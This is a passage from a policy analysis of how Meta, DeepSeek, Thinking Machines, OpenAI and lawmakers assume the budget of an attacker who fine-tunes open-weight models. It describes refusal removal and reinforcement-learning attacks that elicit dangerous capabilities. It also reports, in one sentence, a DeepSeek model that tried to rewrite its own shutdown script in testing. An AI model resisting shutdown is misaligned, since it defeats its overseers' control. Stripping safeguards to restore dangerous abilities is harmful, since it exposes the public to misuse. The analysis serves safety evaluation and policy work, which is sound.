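The table also assumes that the attacker gets everything right the first time. In practice, people try several learning rates, discover faults in the data and start again. Most trials can be small, but a mistake that appears only at full scale wastes a full-scale run. Reducing one expense can also increase another. Chan and colleagues mention a simpler training algorithm that needs less memory than Adam but takes a lot of time and computing to tune.

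Ten engineers on $200,000 a year cost $1 million in six months, so a group at the third level of RAND's scale that paid market wages could spend its whole budget on salaries and have nothing left to rent GPUs.

AI may make the engineering cheaper. Thinking Machines had Inkling fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e". The model wrote the training job, ran it and checked the result in about 27 minutes. The task was easy and could be graded with a few lines of code, whereas restoring a filtered subject would be much harder. But the test suggests that an attacker no longer needs to hire someone for the routine parts of the work.

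A more realistic $1 million attack might therefore spend $300,000 on three engineers for six months, $400,000 on expert exercises, $150,000 on trial runs and $150,000 on the final run. At the prices above, the final run would cover about 1.6 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, roughly a twentieth of the number Thinking Machines used for Inkling. Testers would run very different tests depending on whether they took "$1 million" to mean 2 trillion tokens or 1.6 million attempts on expert-written exercises.

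### Stating a budget so that others can compare it

Research on tamper resistance often states the attacker's budget in training steps or examples, neither of which has a fixed cost. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text, which can be any size. *Deep Ignorance* used 10,000 steps of 30,000 tokens each, or 300 million tokens in total, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. By the formula, that attack would cost about $25 in computing time. Ten thousand steps on Inkling, with a million tokens in each, would cost about $5,000. A safeguard that survives the first attack could fail against the second, even though both would be reported as 10,000 steps.

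Counting examples has the same problem, since one example may be a sentence and another a long program. The attacker can also train on the same examples more than once. Inkling's training on itself used 32 batches three times each, for a total of 96 steps.

Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend measuring attacks by the number of computing operations they use. This number doesn't depend on which GPU the attacker uses, and anyone can convert it to dollars with a factor for the hardware or rental contract. This would make attacks that consist mostly of training much easier to compare. But it would leave out the cost of experts, and an operation used to generate text costs more than one used for training.

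A complete statement of an attacker budget would contain:

- the total in dollars, with its date, and whether it includes wages and hardware the attacker already owns;
- the type and number of GPUs, the hours, the hourly price, and the total operations with the utilisation assumed;
- the model's total and active parameters, and whether the attacker trains all of them or uses low-rank adaptation;
- for supervised fine-tuning, the number of tokens, the batch size, the length of the examples and the number of passes over them;
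- for reinforcement learning, the number and length of the attempts, and what the environments and graders cost to build and run;
- where the data came from, and how many hours experts spent writing or checking them;
- the number of people, their skills and how many months they have;
- how much of the money goes on trials and failed runs;
- any other models or tools the attacker may use.

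## How developers' release rules describe the attacker

Meta, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines each published rules or reasoning for releasing model weights in 2026. Meta and Thinking Machines give no figure for what an attacker might spend, and press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention none. The companies instead describe attackers by, for example, their skill or what they do to the model. All three compare a new model with models or tools that attackers already have.

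### Meta's classes of attacker

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, April 2026) starts from catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta has written one or more threat scenarios describing how someone could cause it with a model's help, and listed the abilities the model would need. Testers then look for those abilities. The same standards apply to open and closed models, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

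Meta says it took state and non-state attackers into account and that its scenarios separate high-skill attackers from low-skill ones. The chemical and biological scenarios are the most specific about who is attacking:

- small cells with low or moderate skill manage complex laboratory work, or make a weak attack more damaging;
- a well-resourced, highly skilled group produces a high-impact agent or upgrades a weaker one;
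- a group with extensive resources speeds up the development of a new biological agent.

These groups resemble levels on RAND's scale, but RAND gave each level a number of people, a length of time and a budget, and Meta gives none of these. One tester could take "well-resourced" to mean $1 million and another $100 million. Meta also ties money to skill, although attackers can have just one of them. Aum Shinrikyo was well funded but lacked the necessary skill in biology, and many of the volunteers who strip refusals from models are skilled but don't have the money.

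Meta doesn't name a state as the attacker in any of the published scenarios, although the group with extensive resources could be a state. Meta expects to revise the framework as people learn more about measuring risks from state actors. It keeps the detailed steps of its scenarios private, so its internal versions may be more exact.

Meta defines its hacking scenarios by how much money or time a model would save, and doesn't describe an attacker. One covers breaking into an organisation's systems "for significantly less cost and/or time" than would be feasible without advanced AI. Another covers finding and exploiting software flaws that would take teams of human experts at least a month, on average, to find. Under one test in version 1.1, which Meta (2025) published as the *Frontier AI Framework*, a model would be a concern if it did the work for much less than criminals charge on the black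 market. Testers can look up some of those prices, such as the average of $439 that The Record cited for access to a hacked company, but the newer wording is harder to quantify.

Cost also appears in a test that Meta calls "net new". Meta includes an outcome in the framework only if nobody can achieve it with existing tools "at that scale / by that threat actor / for that cost". This is the cost of carrying out the attack, which is separate from the cost of restoring the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ransomware attack costs a gang $50,000 today and would cost $5,000 with a released model's full help, but the gang must first spend $250,000 restoring the model's hacking ability. The gang saves $45,000 on each attack, so it recovers its outlay on the sixth. Meta's test covers the fall from $50,000 to $5,000. To know who would bother to restore the model, a developer also needs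 to know the $250,000 restoration cost and estimate how many attacks the gang expects to make.

Meta changed the baseline for this test between the two versions. In 2025 an outcome was net new if people could not achieve it with "existing tools and resources", which could include any chatbot already available for download. The 2026 version adds that they must be working without general-purpose AI, so a harm that existing chatbots have already made easier can still count. But Meta also uses uplift studies, which compare people using the new model with a control group working without it, and in both versions the control group may use existing AI models. Meta therefore decides which harms to consider by comparison with a world without general-purpose AI, but it can measure a model's contribution against the AI that people already have.

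### What Meta does before an open release

Meta tests each model before applying safeguards, and its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign the model a risk level. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the threat scenarios. Meta defines a substantial contribution as being a material factor in the outcome. Meta may release such a model only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is "critical" risk if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a scenario, or if a scenario would depend on the model and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment.

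The label for the high level changed from "Do not release" in the 2025 version to "Deploy with mitigations" in the 2026 version. The practical change may be smaller than the change in labels, since under the older version staff also had to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate. But the new label puts more weight on the safeguards, whose value in an open-weight model depends on who attacks them.

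Meta's 2026 framework is more specific about the attacker's methods than about the attacker's wealth. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who use prompts to get around its refusals. For an open-weight model, Meta also considers "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". It describes all of them as competent and motivated.

Meta also promises to do some of this training itself when it is considering an open release or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. It will train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do. This goes further than removing refusals, because it could also bring out knowledge or skill that the released model doesn't show. Neither the promise nor the attacker who continues training appears in the body of version 1.1, which lists fine-tuning among Meta's own safety measures. Elsewhere,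 version 2 says less about attackers. For example, version 1.1 told testers to prepare the model with tools that "a particular threat actor" might use, while version 2 refers only to tools available in the current ecosystem.

Meta doesn't state how much training it will do. Its document gives no number of GPU-hours, tokens, examples or dollars. It does give other figures, such as the rule that a model needs further hacking tests if it solves at least 75% of simple challenges in any category, given ten attempts at each. One criterion for treating a model as "frontier" is that Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train it. At the prices and efficiency assumed earlier, that much computing would cost about $205 million, and an attacker with $1 million could afford half a percent of it. But the 10^26 figure describes the size of the developer's project and doesn't limit what an attacker might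 do afterward.

Meta instructs people testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, to let an agent generate text up to the model's maximum length or until its performance stops improving. If Meta applied a similar rule to fine-tuning, it might not need to assume a budget, because a richer attacker using the same method could not make a model more dangerous once it had stopped improving. But training may not level off at any affordable sum. Inkling's reasoning scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning. Testers would therefore still have to decide when to stop, because waiting for a plateau could mean spending far more than any plausible criminal would.

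Meta mentions money elsewhere in the document but gives no figures. It says it "may" consider monetary costs and whether an attacker can get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. If a model shows strong hacking ability, Meta says it will study how much the model helps attackers and defenders, taking their funding and skill into account. A tentative passage on drones and robots comes closest to ruling out an attacker for being too rich. Meta could test models for these risks with publicly available scaffolding, meaning software that connects a model to tools and manages its work, on the assumption that anyone with much better private scaffolding could probably build a specialised model anyway. Rosati used the same reasoning to set aside groups able to train their own models, but Meta doesn't extend it to biology or hacking.

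Meta illustrates its safeguard standard with a biology test on which a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Those percentages describe how a closed model behaves when customers use it. They are a poor guide to an open-weight model, since fine-tuning brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero. For an open release, an attacker who continues training the model therefore matters much more than the refusal score, but Meta does not define that attacker's resources.

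The missing figure may still appear after a release. Meta promises a preparedness report for each new frontier model, describing how testers drew out its abilities and the "time and resources spent". Meta also says it will update the report if it later publishes the weights of a closed model. A reader could work out the assumed budget from the report, unless Meta removed the figure as a trade secret, as its framework allows.

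### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model that trails on average may still lead in one area.

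| Level | The model's standing in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, testing without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
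| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A single L3 rating triggers the strictest conditions, even if the model is rated L1 in every other area. This makes sense for open weights, because DeepSeek can't release a model's biology capabilities while withholding its hacking capabilities unless it has found a way to separate them.

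A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards. DeepSeek bases its red lines on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five red lines across the four risk areas and defines them by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

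A description of the attacker would belong under "threat source." The same biological ability could cross a red line if the source is a skilled group with a laboratory but not if it is a beginner working alone. For loss of control, the source is presumably the model itself. The press accounts don't report which threat sources DeepSeek considers or what resources it assumes they have.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's estimate for each harm records severity, likelihood, uncertainty, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. Estimating the likelihood of misuse requires some idea of who might attempt it and what resources they would have, so DeepSeek can hardly avoid assuming something about attackers. That assumption may exist in its internal records, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits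 and doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. A future model card will have to give the reasons for a release, which might reveal part of the assumption.

### Testing without filters

DeepSeek's policy requires every candidate for open release to be tested without the filters that its hosted service uses, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

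With the filters off, the model behaves as it would for someone who downloads it and runs it unchanged. It still has the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights, which an attacker can remove cheaply. None of the press accounts mentions a test in which DeepSeek fine-tunes the model to remove refusals or teach it a dangerous subject. If the full policy contains no such test, DeepSeek is assuming an attacker who spends nothing on changing the weights.

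The order of DeepSeek's evaluation creates a related difficulty. 程 reports that testers ask what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the safeguards available in that release channel are enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives deception as an example: a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. Separating ability from inclination is useful for a hosted service, where customers get the model as DeepSeek trained it. But anyone with the weights can change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning it. If DeepSeek treats an open-weight model as safer because it is unwilling to help with a cyberattack, it is relying on an inclination that may cost an attacker a few hundred dollars to change.

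The size of the safety margin also depends on the assumed attacker budget. In the earlier invented biology example, the unaltered model had a margin of 45 points below the dangerous level. The margin fell to 25 points after $200 of refusal removal and 15 after $10,000 of fine-tuning, and disappeared at $250,000. A developer could truthfully document any of these margins for the same weights, so a documented margin means little unless the developer also records what the testers spent.

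One of DeepSeek's conditions could partly make up for this. 程 reports that for L2 models the company will prioritise mitigations that keep working after release. Refusals and hosted filters do badly by that standard, while *Deep Ignorance* found that removing dangerous documents from the training data does better. DeepSeek also lists licence terms among its safeguards for open models, but a criminal group has little reason to obey them.

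It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. 观察者网, a Chinese news site, reported on 4 December that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and based its description of the policy on copies saved by social media users. It gave no reason for the removal, and ChinaTechNews did not mention the removal when it described the policy a day later. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or it may be correcting the document.

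观察者网 also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models so that publishing the weights is less risky. This would make hacking a withheld capability, but 观察者网's report mentions no assumed attacker for either company.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines altered its own model before releasing it. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how it decided to publish Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly considered whether their weights would add material risk to that already posed by existing open-weight models. It concluded that this was unlikely.

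The developer based the decision on its own safety tests, tests by four outside organisations and what it describes as a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities. The outside testers included FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking abilities. None of them found a capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow.

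For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them, then ran them on its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. The retrained versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company rightly says that no developer should treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open release.

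Neither this account nor the model card from Thinking Machines Lab states how much computing time or data the study used or names a class of attacker. From the description, the attack seems fairly cheap. Renting the eight B300 GPUs that Inkling needs would cost about $2,100 for a full day at the November prices used earlier, and removing refusals may take less than a day. The study itself could have cost much more.

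"Worst case" is also a strong term for training a model to comply with requests. An attacker with $1 million could also pay specialists to write exercises, then train Inkling on them. Thinking Machines doesn't report trying this, so its study gives good evidence about what a hobbyist could do but much weaker evidence about a well-funded group.

The comparison with other models partly makes up for the missing budget. If an attacker could get just as far by spending the same money on a model that is already public, Inkling adds little risk, however much the attacker has. But this holds only if the two models respond equally well to training. Suppose both score 35% on a dangerous test once their refusals are gone, and $250,000 of training then takes the new model to 60% and the older one to 45%. A test that stopped at refusal removal would rate them as equal. Thinking Machines did consider whether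 Inkling's capacity for customisation could make harmful abilities easier to use, but it doesn't report comparing how far attackers could train Inkling and its rivals.

The company also doesn't say whether the comparison models still refused harmful requests. If they did, the comparison was stricter for Inkling than necessary, which would strengthen the finding.

Inkling's ordinary test results support the view that it was not the strongest downloadable model. Thinking Machines Lab lists it at 63.8% on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, compared with 82.7% for GLM 5.2, another open-weight model. Coding skill is only a rough guide to hacking skill, but Inkling would probably have been at L1 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's policy, which allows release at that level after an ordinary evaluation.

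For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes releasing in stages. A developer could begin with limited access to a hosted model, then open it to the public under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. A fine-tuning service such as Tinker could be one of the stages, because staff can monitor customers and cut off their access. This could give the developer some evidence of what outsiders can train the model to do before it irreversibly releases the weights. But serious attackers would have good reason to wait for the weights, because they could then work unobserved. Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, and plans to publish more detailed criteria.

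### The rules side by side

The table includes both versions of Meta's framework because the training test is new in version 2.

| Rule or assessment | Attacker | Sum | How the developer alters the model for testing | Main comparison | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 1.1 | State and non-state, high- and low-skill | None | Adds tools; no attack by fine-tuning described | Existing tools and similar models | No release at high risk unless safeguards reduce it |
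| Meta, version 2 | The same classes, and anyone able to continue training | None | Trains it in the dangerous subject | Tools without general-purpose AI, and similar models | Release once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| DeepSeek's policy summary | "Threat source", according to 观察者网, with no details reported | None reported | Turns off service filters | Strongest open-weight and leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews | Conditions rise from L1 to L3 |
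| Inkling, by Thinking Machines | Someone who removes refusals | None | Fine-tunes it to comply | Existing open-weight models | Weights released |

Meta, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines all compare their models with other models, and DeepSeek and Thinking Machines rely mainly on this comparison. Of the three, only Meta names classes of attacker. The documents from Meta and Thinking Machines and the reports on DeepSeek state no sum for the attacker's budget. OpenAI, by contrast, assumed a seven-figure computing budget when it tested gpt-oss.

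Developers have practical reasons to prefer a comparison. They can run the same tests on two models in a few days, while estimating what a terrorist group would pay to alter one relies on patchy historical evidence. A comparison also answers the reasonable objection to holding a model back that attackers can already download something as good. But it works best for a model that trails others, as Inkling did. A developer releasing the most capable open-weight model in biology cannot point to an equally good download. It would have to show that the model stays below the dangerous level after an attacker has tried to improve it, which requires deciding how much the attacker can spend.

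## Cost and compute lines in law and official guidance

Lawmakers and regulators have given specific figures for cost and compute, which most developers don't. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and in 2025 the European Commission set a threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original model. But these thresholds mainly determine who is responsible for a modified model, and they don't specify which attacker a developer should assume before release.

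### California's test for altered models

SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, test the models and hire auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A fine-tuned version became a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. Whoever did that much fine-tuning took on a developer's duties for the result. Otherwise, the altered copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer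 remained responsible for it. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives.

The original developer had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing to train a model and published the weights, and a gang then spent $200 to remove the refusals and used the model to shut down a power grid. If the company's lack of care had materially enabled the attack, the state's Attorney General could have sought damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of the training cost, or $20 million.

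Read literally, SB 1047's definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so the gang's $200 job might fall outside it. That probably wasn't the intention. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) analysis of an earlier version counts every copy fine-tuned below the operations limit as a derivative. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary on the bill, also treats fine-tunes costing less than $10 million as the original developer's responsibility.

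A modifier had to pass both the compute test and the $10 million test, and in practice the compute test was harder to pass. At the November 2026 prices used earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations on H100s would cost about $61 million. Zvi expected that cost to fall below $10 million by January 2027, which would have made the dollar figure the effective line, but H100 rental prices have not fallen nearly that far.

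The original developer would therefore have stayed responsible for modifications costing $10 million or more in computing alone. RAND uses $10 million as the upper limit on the budget for an entire operation by a leading state-sponsored group. The bill required developers to take reasonable care and to have a testing procedure that described how it assessed the risks of later modifications, but it didn't require them to withstand an attacker with that budget. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company that tested only refusal removal might then have looked careless compared with one that assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

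The bill described a powerful attacker in one place, where it required developers to protect the models under their control against "advanced persistent threats", meaning adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. This was a duty to keep intruders out, so it gave little guidance on what people might do with weights the developer had chosen to publish.

### Objections and replies

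Legislators tried several other tests before settling on that line. A version from May 2024 counted a model as hazardous even if the danger appeared only after fine-tuning by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected that this was too broad. The objection was sound because the clause put no limit on the experts' spending. If enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues state, a developer could hardly ever rule out that experts with unlimited budgets could make its model hazardous.

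In June the bill made a modifier responsible for a model if they used more than 25% of the original training compute. The 2024 post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* defends this rule, arguing that below 25% the original developer did most of the work and should bear the consequences. Developers also had to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had exceeded 25%. Later that month the Assembly committee's version replaced the percentage with the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

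The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained in August that the bill set no minimum cost for derivatives, so a startup that changed a covered model in any way would fall under the law. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then added the $10 million condition. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that anyone spending less than that on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer, and that no agency could change the sum. This addressed the complaint about small modifiers, but the original developer remained answerable for what those modifiers did.

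Critics thought the duty SB 1047 placed on developers was unfair. In a commentary for *Fortune*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that no developer can predict every use of a model. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) objected to holding developers responsible for a model after somebody had removed all its protections. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) compared the duty to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would write a ransom note with it. They wanted each party's responsibility to match its ability to cause or reduce harm.

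In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. The August amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care, which doesn't require anyone to foresee every misuse. Calvin added that a developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

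These replies address much of the complaint about unpredictable uses. Refusal removal is predictable, since hobbyists routinely do it to popular open models. If a developer's responsibility ended as soon as anyone altered the weights, it could add refusals that cost $200 to remove and bear no responsibility once someone removed them. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* similarly argues that ending responsibility at the first fine-tune is close to having no rules for open models. Licence terms don't reliably prevent misuse either. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, cites an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms.

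The critics have a better case about expensive attacks. A developer can cheaply test what happens when someone removes a model's refusals, but it might have to spend millions to learn what a team of specialists could do in a year. The principle that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face proposed doesn't settle how much the developer should spend. Only the developer can reduce harm before release, and it can do very little afterward.

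### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how the model works. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by PYMNTS. The guidelines' rough indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

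Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says that the modifier's duties then cover only the modification, and that the rule doesn't apply to the original developer's further training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will cross the threshold only in exceptional circumstances. For Inkling, a third of the training compute would cost about $7.6 million at the prices used earlier.

An earlier draft set a much lower line, about 3 × 10^21 operations according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That would cost roughly $6,000, which a serious hobbyist project could have reached. The final rule instead depends on the original model's training compute, which developers often keep secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that modifiers who cannot be expected to know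 this figure can use a third of 10^25 operations if the original model is in the Act's "systemic risk" class, or a third of 10^23 if it isn't. Those amounts would cost about $6.8 million and $68,000.

None of these figures implies an attacker budget. The rule sets when legitimate businesses must file paperwork, and a criminal group that retrains a model won't comply with it. A modification can also be very dangerous while falling far below the threshold. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, although it could arguably meet the broader test of a significant change in systemic risk.

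### Attackers described in the EU code and US guidance

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance with the AI Act. Its 2025 safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, evaluators should match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being studied. Safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and developers should proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter sets no figure for the attacker's budget, so developers have to work out what each kind of misuser could do.

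A novice can cause harm with an open-weight model that an expert has altered, so the person whose resources evaluators need to match may be the expert. Evaluators who tested only what a novice could get out of the model without help would underestimate the risk.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by whether they could make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons. A model met the definition even if it came with safeguards against such use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

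The 2024 NTIA report, written under President Biden's executive order on AI, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It advised the government to collect evidence about their marginal risk and be ready to act if the evidence changed. The report gave a price for removing Llama 2's safety tuning but didn't use it to set a limit on releases.

NIST, the federal standards agency, issued two drafts of its voluntary guidance *AI 800-1*, in July 2024 and January 2025. Both ask developers to write threat profiles of the people who might misuse a model and to estimate the risk before deployment. The second draft gave more attention to open models and to marginal risk. Two developers following it could justify testing the same model against very different attackers, such as a criminal group with $1 million or a lone beginner.

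### The June 2026 executive order

The federal government's newer approach is based on what a model can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order issued on 2 June, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

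The order states no training cost, number of operations or attacker budget. The classified benchmark may contain some of these, but an outsider can't tell whether the testers fine-tune a model or only prompt it. This matters because a model just below the threshold as released might exceed it after a few thousand dollars of training. The order doesn't mention open weights. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model, so a developer could decline the review and still publish. The review covers only hacking, so it wouldn't identify a model that is dangerous mainly in biology.

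State laws still apply, although Pillsbury (2026) reports a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some of them. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is narrower than SB 1047. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments excluded models below a compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. Both thresholds measure the size of the developer's project or business, not the resources of an attacker.

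### One model under three tests

Limits based on a fixed dollar amount, a share of compute or a described attacker can classify the same alteration differently. The table applies all three to hypothetical alterations of Inkling. It uses SB 1047's $10 million figure on its own because Inkling's training was too small for the bill to cover. The described attacker is a criminal group that can spend $1 million in total.

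| Alteration of Inkling | Computing cost | $10 million sum | One-third share | Criminal group with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | $200 | Original developer answers | Modifier is not a provider | Testers should try it |
| Reinforcement learning on expert exercises, $1 million in total | $300,000 | Original developer answers | Modifier is not a provider | Testers should try it |
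| Large retraining | $9 million | Original developer answers | Modifier becomes a provider | Beyond the group's means |
| Larger retraining | $12 million | Modifier answers | Modifier becomes a provider | Beyond the group's means |

The tests differ most clearly on the $9 million retraining. The original developer remains responsible for it under the sum test, the modifier becomes responsible under the share test, and a release test based on the criminal group excludes it. The second row shows another weakness of the two compute-based tests, which leave out $700,000 of the attacker's spending because it went on engineers and exercises.

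A threshold set as a share of training compute also rises with the compute used to train the model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a third would cost about $680 million, far more than any criminal group could spend. The danger of an alteration doesn't depend on how much the original model cost, though a share may be a fair way to decide who made most of the resulting model. A fixed sum doesn't grow with the model, but the compute it buys changes with GPU prices. A description of the attacker suits a release decision better than either, but a regulator would find it harder to check unless it included the attacker's money, skills and time.

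SB 1047 separately prohibited a developer from publishing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A sufficiently expensive fine-tune was no longer a derivative, so the line for responsibility also limited which alterations counted directly in the release decision. However, the developer's testing procedure still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model.

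## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss against a seven-figure attacker

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said in July that more safety tests were necessary, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. For OpenAI's test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on GPU time. They attacked the model as they thought such an attacker would, then measured how dangerous it had become.

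OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes and ran this test on the larger one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 117 billion parameters for it, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. The model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, so it is far cheaper to run than Inkling.

### The assumed attacker

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates describe only the model as released, which an attacker can change. They assume an attacker who knows machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect training data on a dangerous subject. This attacker can spend, for example, "7 figures USD in GPU hours", but lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

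This budget covers only GPU time, not wages or data. A group that spent $1 million on GPUs and also paid ten engineers would exceed RAND's ceiling for a criminal or terrorist operation. At the top of the seven-figure range, the GPU bill alone would nearly reach RAND's $10 million ceiling for a leading state-sponsored group.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for two dangers, biology and hacking. It left out AI self-improvement, the third category it tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the dangerous level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. The model would fail the test if it reached "High" capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful uplift.

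### The training runs

OpenAI began the attack by removing gpt-oss's refusals, as described earlier, and then trained the model in each dangerous subject. Thinking Machines' later study of Inkling apparently stopped roughly after the first step.

For biology, the researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it to search while it reasoned. They drew the exercises from public biology question sets, OpenAI's internal sets and the browsing tasks the company had used to train its Deep Research tool. In early experiments, the model was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

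For hacking, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with standard hacking tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The researchers kept professional-level challenges and five simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for the final test.

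### Biology results

OpenAI compared the altered model with human experts, o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines results from the study and the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making and releasing a biological weapon | About 20% | Above | Within noise of the three open models |
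| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge (know-how that is rarely written down) | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an 80th-percentile expert | Between the two | About level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54%, with a median expert at 42% | Below both | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for an 80th-percentile expert | Below | Below o3, clearly above the open models |

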